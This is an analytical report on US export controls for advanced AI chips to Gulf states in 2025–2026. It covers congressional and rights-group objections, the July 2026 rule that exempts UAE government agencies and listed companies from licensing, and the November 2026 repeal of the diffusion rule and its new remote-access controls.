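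Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, one of the seven, raised a similar objection to the November approvals. In the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Trump Administration’s Decision to Authorize AI-Chip Exports to Saudi Arabia and UAE* (2025), he called them "an extraordinary national security mistake" made without guardrails. The Commerce Department said it had imposed strict guardrails but kept them private, so outsiders could not judge whether they would work.

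### Who asked for human-rights conditions

Hawkins and colleagues reported that, before the deals were announced, some US officials questioned whether it was wise to send advanced AI to Gulf states with questionable human-rights records. The clearest public request for a human-rights condition on chips came from eight Democratic senators, led by Elizabeth Warren and including the minority leader, Chuck Schumer. In a May 19 letter to Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, they wrote that any deal should include "important guardrails on human rights" as well as safeguards against passing the technology to Russia or China (Senate Democrats, 2025).

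The eight signatories did not say what those guardrails should be. They did not ask for a ban on sales to security services or for a human-rights plan like the one the diffusion rule required. Most of their letter dealt with China, American jobs and the chip shortage. They listed mass surveillance among the dangers of powerful AI but did not link it to anything the Saudi or Emirati governments had done. Three of the eight (Warner, Chris Coons and Jack Reed) had also signed the joint statement three days earlier, which called for security standards but not human-rights conditions.

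The administration's known response addressed only diversion. It insisted that the UAE agreement had safeguards against diversion but had not responded to requests for comment on the Saudi deal, according to Export Compliance Daily's *More Democratic Lawmakers Criticize US AI Deals With UAE, Saudis* (2025). There is no public sign that Lutnick or Rubio answered the senators' point about human rights.

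Rights groups criticized the Gulf governments more directly. Americans for Democracy & Human Rights in Bahrain (ADHRB), an advocacy group, wanted the United States to refuse Saudi Arabia the chips rather than attach conditions to their sale. In *US-Saudi AI Deal and the Dangers of AI Surveillance in Saudi Arabia* (2025), it argued that the kingdom's surveillance of its own people showed that the country "should not be allowed access to cutting-edge AI chips". ADHRB expected Saudi authorities to use facial recognition to identify critics from street cameras and social media posts, and noted that the country had only unenforceable guidelines on AI. The group had no evidence that Humain's chips would be used this way. It acknowledged that cities around the world already use facial recognition, so withholding GB300s might have limited the scale of such surveillance without preventing it.

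The Gulf Centre for Human Rights objected that economic and national interests had pushed human rights aside, both in the Gulf deals and in the administration's AI plan of July 2025 (*In the “AI race” human rights should not be left behind*, 2025). The digital-rights group SMEX warned that governments with a history of abusing surveillance powers were gaining more advanced tools.

The UAE's conduct in Sudan led to a more concrete attempt to block American exports, though of weapons rather than chips. In May 2025 four Democratic senators and Bernie Sanders introduced resolutions to block three arms sales to the UAE, The Jakarta Post (2025) reported, and House Democrats did the same. They cited concerns that the UAE was arming the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group in Sudan's civil war. The UAE has repeatedly denied this, though several independent investigations have indicated that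 it supplied weapons, according to Just Security. The State Department had concluded in January 2025 that members of the group had committed genocide. One sponsor, Senator Chris Van Hollen, also signed the letter on chips, which did not mention Sudan.

The published terms contain no human-rights condition. The White House fact sheets on the two countries, the Commerce Department's statements of May and November, and the Emirati summary of the framework do not mention human rights. The nearest phrase is the Emirati summary's reference to efforts to "responsibly deploy AI infrastructure". Under Biden, the US and UAE governments had declared their intention to promote AI that would "safeguard human rights and fundamental freedoms" in the UAE Embassy's *United States and United Arab Emirates Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), but they did not make chip sales depend on this shared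 principle.

The unpublished licenses could still contain a condition, and some members of Congress could check. The Export Control Reform Act requires the Commerce Department to give license applications and conditions to the leaders of the relevant committees, including the senior minority members, when they ask. In December 2025 Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks used that power, according to *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute* (2025), from Meeks's office. They complained that Kessler had approved the Gulf sales despite concerns about the two countries' human-rights records and ties to China, but they requested records about a different decision, to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

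## The UAE's favored status and the formal end of the diffusion rule, 2026

On July 10, 2026, the UAE became the first Gulf state since the 2023 curbs whose government could receive advanced American AI chips without a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the change in a final rule published in the Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. The exemption also covers G42, whose only announced approval until then was for the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. BIS set no limit on quantity in the new rule.

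### How the UAE rule works

BIS first moved the UAE into country group A:5, the most favored group, and removed it from the groups for chemical and biological concerns (D:3) and missile concerns (D:4). This opened more license exceptions, which let exporters ship certain goods without applying for a license. For example, an exporter can now use the exception for temporary exports to show a drone subject to missile technology controls at an Emirati trade fair. BIS expected the whole rule to save only about 50 license applications a year.

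On its own, the move to A:5 would have ended the license requirement for chips. BIS was by then enforcing that requirement only as it had stood in October 2023, when A:5 countries were exempt unless the buyer had a parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. A startup in Dubai would have had the same access as one in Warsaw. BIS instead kept the requirement for the UAE alone and exempted a list of approved entities:

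| Approved entity | Advanced chips without a license | Other sensitive goods without a license |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and armed forces | Yes | Yes |
| G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 | Yes, until April 6, 2027 | No |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes |

The last column refers to License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which covers some military items, satellites and industrial technology. BIS said it would let the American companies bring in security equipment, such as thermal cameras, for their data centers.

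The exemption applies only if the recipient and every end user are on the list. A Dubai distributor can therefore buy servers on Microsoft's behalf, but an exporter cannot use Microsoft's approval to supply an Emirati bank. State-owned corporations and government contractors do not count as government agencies, so the national oil company would need a license for chips that the energy ministry could import without one.

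Any other company, Emirati or American, can ask to join the list by requesting an advisory opinion from BIS. The Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which help review ordinary license applications, have no stated role in the decision. For STA, BIS said it would assess American national security and foreign policy interests case by case and would consider the applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record". It gave no separate criteria for chips.

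The rule gives G42 and Core42 a 270-day approval that expires automatically on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS said that if the two fail to "become U.S. companies" by that date, they will have to apply like any other company to keep their status. It did not define the phrase, which could mean anything from a new place of incorporation to a change of owners. The difference matters because G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, and a new American headquarters would not necessarily loosen the Emirati state's control.

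### Why the UAE got better terms

BIS put the military relationship first, citing decades of cooperation against Iran and its allies. It wrote that the UAE had "played a key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026, but did not describe that role. It also pointed to the UAE's designation as a Major Defense Partner in September 2024. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, says that only India shared that status at the time and that the designation does not itself authorize any exports.

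The commercial reasons were that the UAE is the United States' largest trading partner in the Middle East and a major investor in the country. BIS valued the investment at more than $1 trillion, which presumably includes the UAE's 2025 pledge of $1.4 trillion.

BIS also praised the UAE's own export controls, calling the country a regional leader, and said that an American export control officer stationed there works with the authorities to stop smuggling. Of the reasons BIS gave, this is the most relevant to diversion, but BIS only partly acted on it. It kept the license requirement for every company outside the list, which suggests that it trusts particular recipients more than the country.

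### What the UAE rule means for human rights

Human rights are not among the stated reasons or criteria. "Foreign policy interests" could include them, since protecting human rights is part of foreign policy under the 2018 export control statute. But officials can approve a company without considering human rights.

The bigger change is that BIS approved Emirati state agencies as a class, without vetting them individually, and did not exclude the police or intelligence services. Until July, an Emirati security service that wanted H100s needed a license, and US officials could in principle have applied the general human-rights provision of 2020 when reviewing its application. Now it doesn't have to apply. The diffusion rule would have let BIS name a security service that data center operators must not support, but under the UAE rule such a service is an approved customer in its own right.

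BIS can still act against a particular agency. Under the Federal Register notice, approval does not override part 744 of the regulations, which restricts dangerous end uses and blacklisted users. BIS has used part 744's Entity List on human-rights grounds, including against police bodies in Xinjiang in 2019. But listing a UAE agency would require the United States to blacklist part of a partner government, probably after the abuse had occurred.

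BIS lists crime control among the reasons for control that STA can now overcome for approved Emirati entities, but section 740.20 of the regulations still excludes equipment for executions, implements of torture, restraints such as leg irons, stun weapons, and devices for secretly intercepting communications from the exception. Fingerprint computers are not on that list, so an Emirati police force could qualify for them unless one of the general restrictions on license exceptions applies.

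Buyers in the UAE may also find it easier to get some hacking tools, because BIS said that more of License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports would become available for the country. The exception covers products for creating and controlling software that breaks into devices, along with some systems for monitoring internet traffic. It generally bars government users in the D groups, but the UAE no longer belongs to any of them. Exporters still cannot use the exception if they have reason to know that the buyer will break into a system without its owner's permission, but they make that judgment themselves, before any official sees the sale.

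The Emirati military also became eligible for certain military items without a license. BIS did not mention the war in Sudan, over which senators had tried to block arms sales to the UAE a year earlier.

### MGX and the stablecoin

Although MGX is not on the list, BIS also said that it "intends to favorably review" license applications involving the company for semiconductors and servers bound for the UAE. MGX is an Abu Dhabi investment firm that G42 and the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala founded in 2024. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, also chairs G42. BIS gave no reason for singling out MGX.

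MGX had already done business with World Liberty Financial, a company in which President Trump's family has a large stake. Its founders include a son of Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy. In 2025 MGX used World Liberty's stablecoin, USD1, to pay for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a dollar. The issuer invests the dollars it takes in and keeps the interest, so $2 billion in tokens would bring in about $80 million a year at 4 percent, as long as holders did not cash them in.

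In May 2025, more than a year before the UAE rule, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jeff Merkley asked the Office of Government Ethics to investigate the payment, warning that it exposed the government to foreign influence and a possible exchange of favors. The White House has responded to such criticism by saying that the president's assets are in a trust managed by his children and that there is no conflict of interest. The trust keeps the president out of day-to-day management, but the family can still profit. None of this shows that MGX received its promise because of the payment. The defense and investment ties that BIS cited could explain generous treatment of the UAE as a whole, but they do not explain why BIS named MGX.

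### A rule that nobody had repealed

When BIS wrote the UAE rule, the diffusion rule was still in the regulations, though BIS no longer enforced it. In November 2025 Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, whether the press release announcing the pause in enforcement was itself legally a rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. On February 26, 2026, BIS sent the White House budget office a regulation to rescind parts of the diffusion rule, then withdrew it about two weeks later, Chemical Facility Security News reported in *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

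The delay left exporters unsure which requirements BIS had suspended. The uncertainty mattered most for Chinese companies abroad, because the diffusion rule had rewritten the older provision that covered them. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance saying that, despite its pause, exporters still needed a license to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China, wherever the chips were going. The pause did not lift this requirement because it was older than the diffusion rule (Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026)). Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* traces the requirement to November 2023. Exporters therefore needed a license throughout the pause to sell these chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Dubai or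 Riyadh.

BIS said that "bona fide" data center operators that already had chips and were otherwise following the rules could keep using and servicing them until further notice. Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that BIS did not define "bona fide".

### The November 2026 rule

BIS finally repealed most of the diffusion rule on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This was an interim final rule, meaning that it took effect at once while BIS accepted comments. Its authorship was unusual. According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau's own press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.)

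The repeal removed the worldwide license requirement and with it the legal basis for the three tiers. BIS restored the earlier requirement for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk of diversion. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept a few parts of the diffusion rule, including a license exception for chip manufacturing. Little changed in practice for Gulf states in D:4, since BIS had never stopped requiring licenses there.

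The UAE's position is less clear. In July, BIS kept the UAE's license requirement for the most powerful chips by continuing to enforce the worldwide provision there, but it repealed that provision in November. The UAE had also left D:4, so the restored requirement for that group does not apply to it. An unlisted Emirati company therefore needs a license only if BIS preserved the UAE requirement in some other way. BIS described the requirement for the five new countries as an addition to "current license requirements", which suggests that it meant to preserve the UAE's, and a careful exporter would assume so.

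#### Renting chips to Chinese companies

The main purpose of the November rule was to close a gap in the old controls. BIS had concluded in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014 that selling computing power over the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

Exporters now need a license for advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or with an ultimate parent there. Dividing by the H100's score gives the size of the allowance:

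12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = about 758 H100s

A data center in Abu Dhabi could rent 700 H100s to a Chinese developer without a license under this provision, because their total of about 11.1 million TPP is below the threshold. Renting out 1,000 H100s, or 15.8 million TPP, would require a license. The operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the work between two sites that run as one system, because BIS adds up the computing power of linked data centers. It also cannot avoid the requirement by taking on the customer after the chips arrive, since a later change of use requires a license too. Officials will review applications case by case.

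This control applies even to the UAE's approved entities, because BIS placed it in part 744 and had said in July that approval could not override that part. G42 can therefore import any number of chips without a license, but it needs one to rent more than the equivalent of about 758 H100s to Chinese companies. Operators that were already above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, to get a license, or they "face future export restrictions".

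BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that selects videos or products for a user, because it did not consider them the same kind of threat. A Chinese social media company could therefore rent a large cluster in the Gulf to run its feed. The operator would have to know whether the company was also training other models on the cluster, which may be hard to tell from outside.

BIS justified the control by citing the danger that AI could support foreign militaries and intelligence services. It listed weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation, but left out mass surveillance and other human-rights violations, which the diffusion rule had included in its comparable list.

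#### What became of the human-rights test

The human-rights requirement for validated end users was still in the regulations on August 26, 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*. BIS had shelved it more than a year earlier.

The November rule probably deleted the human-rights requirement. BIS said it was rescinding the diffusion rule's regulatory changes, which included the requirement, and it amended part 748, where the requirement appeared. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, reports that BIS removed the entire framework for data center validated end users. But it does not mention the human-rights requirement, and it is a weak authority on a point of law because it was written to recommend Nvidia's stock. Morrison Foerster says more carefully that BIS removed "most" of the diffusion rule,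 so the requirement might have survived.

Whether the human rights test survived makes little difference to Gulf buyers. If BIS abolished the validated end-user program, there is no status to apply for and the test no longer applies to anyone. If BIS only undid the January 2025 changes, the program would return to its October 2024 version, which did not list human rights among its criteria. Even if the test survived, the UAE's largest buyers could ignore it, because they no longer need validated status to avoid licensing.

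### Where each Gulf state stands

By December 2026 the six Gulf states, which the United States had treated alike in 2023, were in two very different positions.

| Buyer of advanced chips | License needed in December 2026? |
|---|---|
| UAE government agency | No |
| G42 or Core42, in the UAE | No, until April 6, 2027 |
| One of the eight listed American companies, in the UAE | No |
| MGX, in the UAE | Yes, with a promise of favorable review |
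| Any other company in the UAE | Yes under the July rule, though its legal basis is now less clear |
| Government or company in Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain or Oman | Yes |
| Company with a Chinese parent, anywhere in the Gulf | Yes |

The other five states remain in D:4, and their governments have no exemption. If officials review applications as they did under the October 2023 rule, most buyers there will have a presumption of approval. Licenses for those buyers and for Emirati companies outside the list remain the only ones in the Gulf to which the 2020 human-rights provision clearly can apply.

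Saudi Arabia has the most to lose from the difference. Humain's November 2025 authorization covers only a small part of the chips the company plans to install, so it will need further approval for the rest. American companies are also worse off there than in the UAE. Oracle can equip a data center in Abu Dhabi without a license, and in Singapore too if its supplier files the required reports, but the exporter has to apply for a license to send the same chips to Riyadh.
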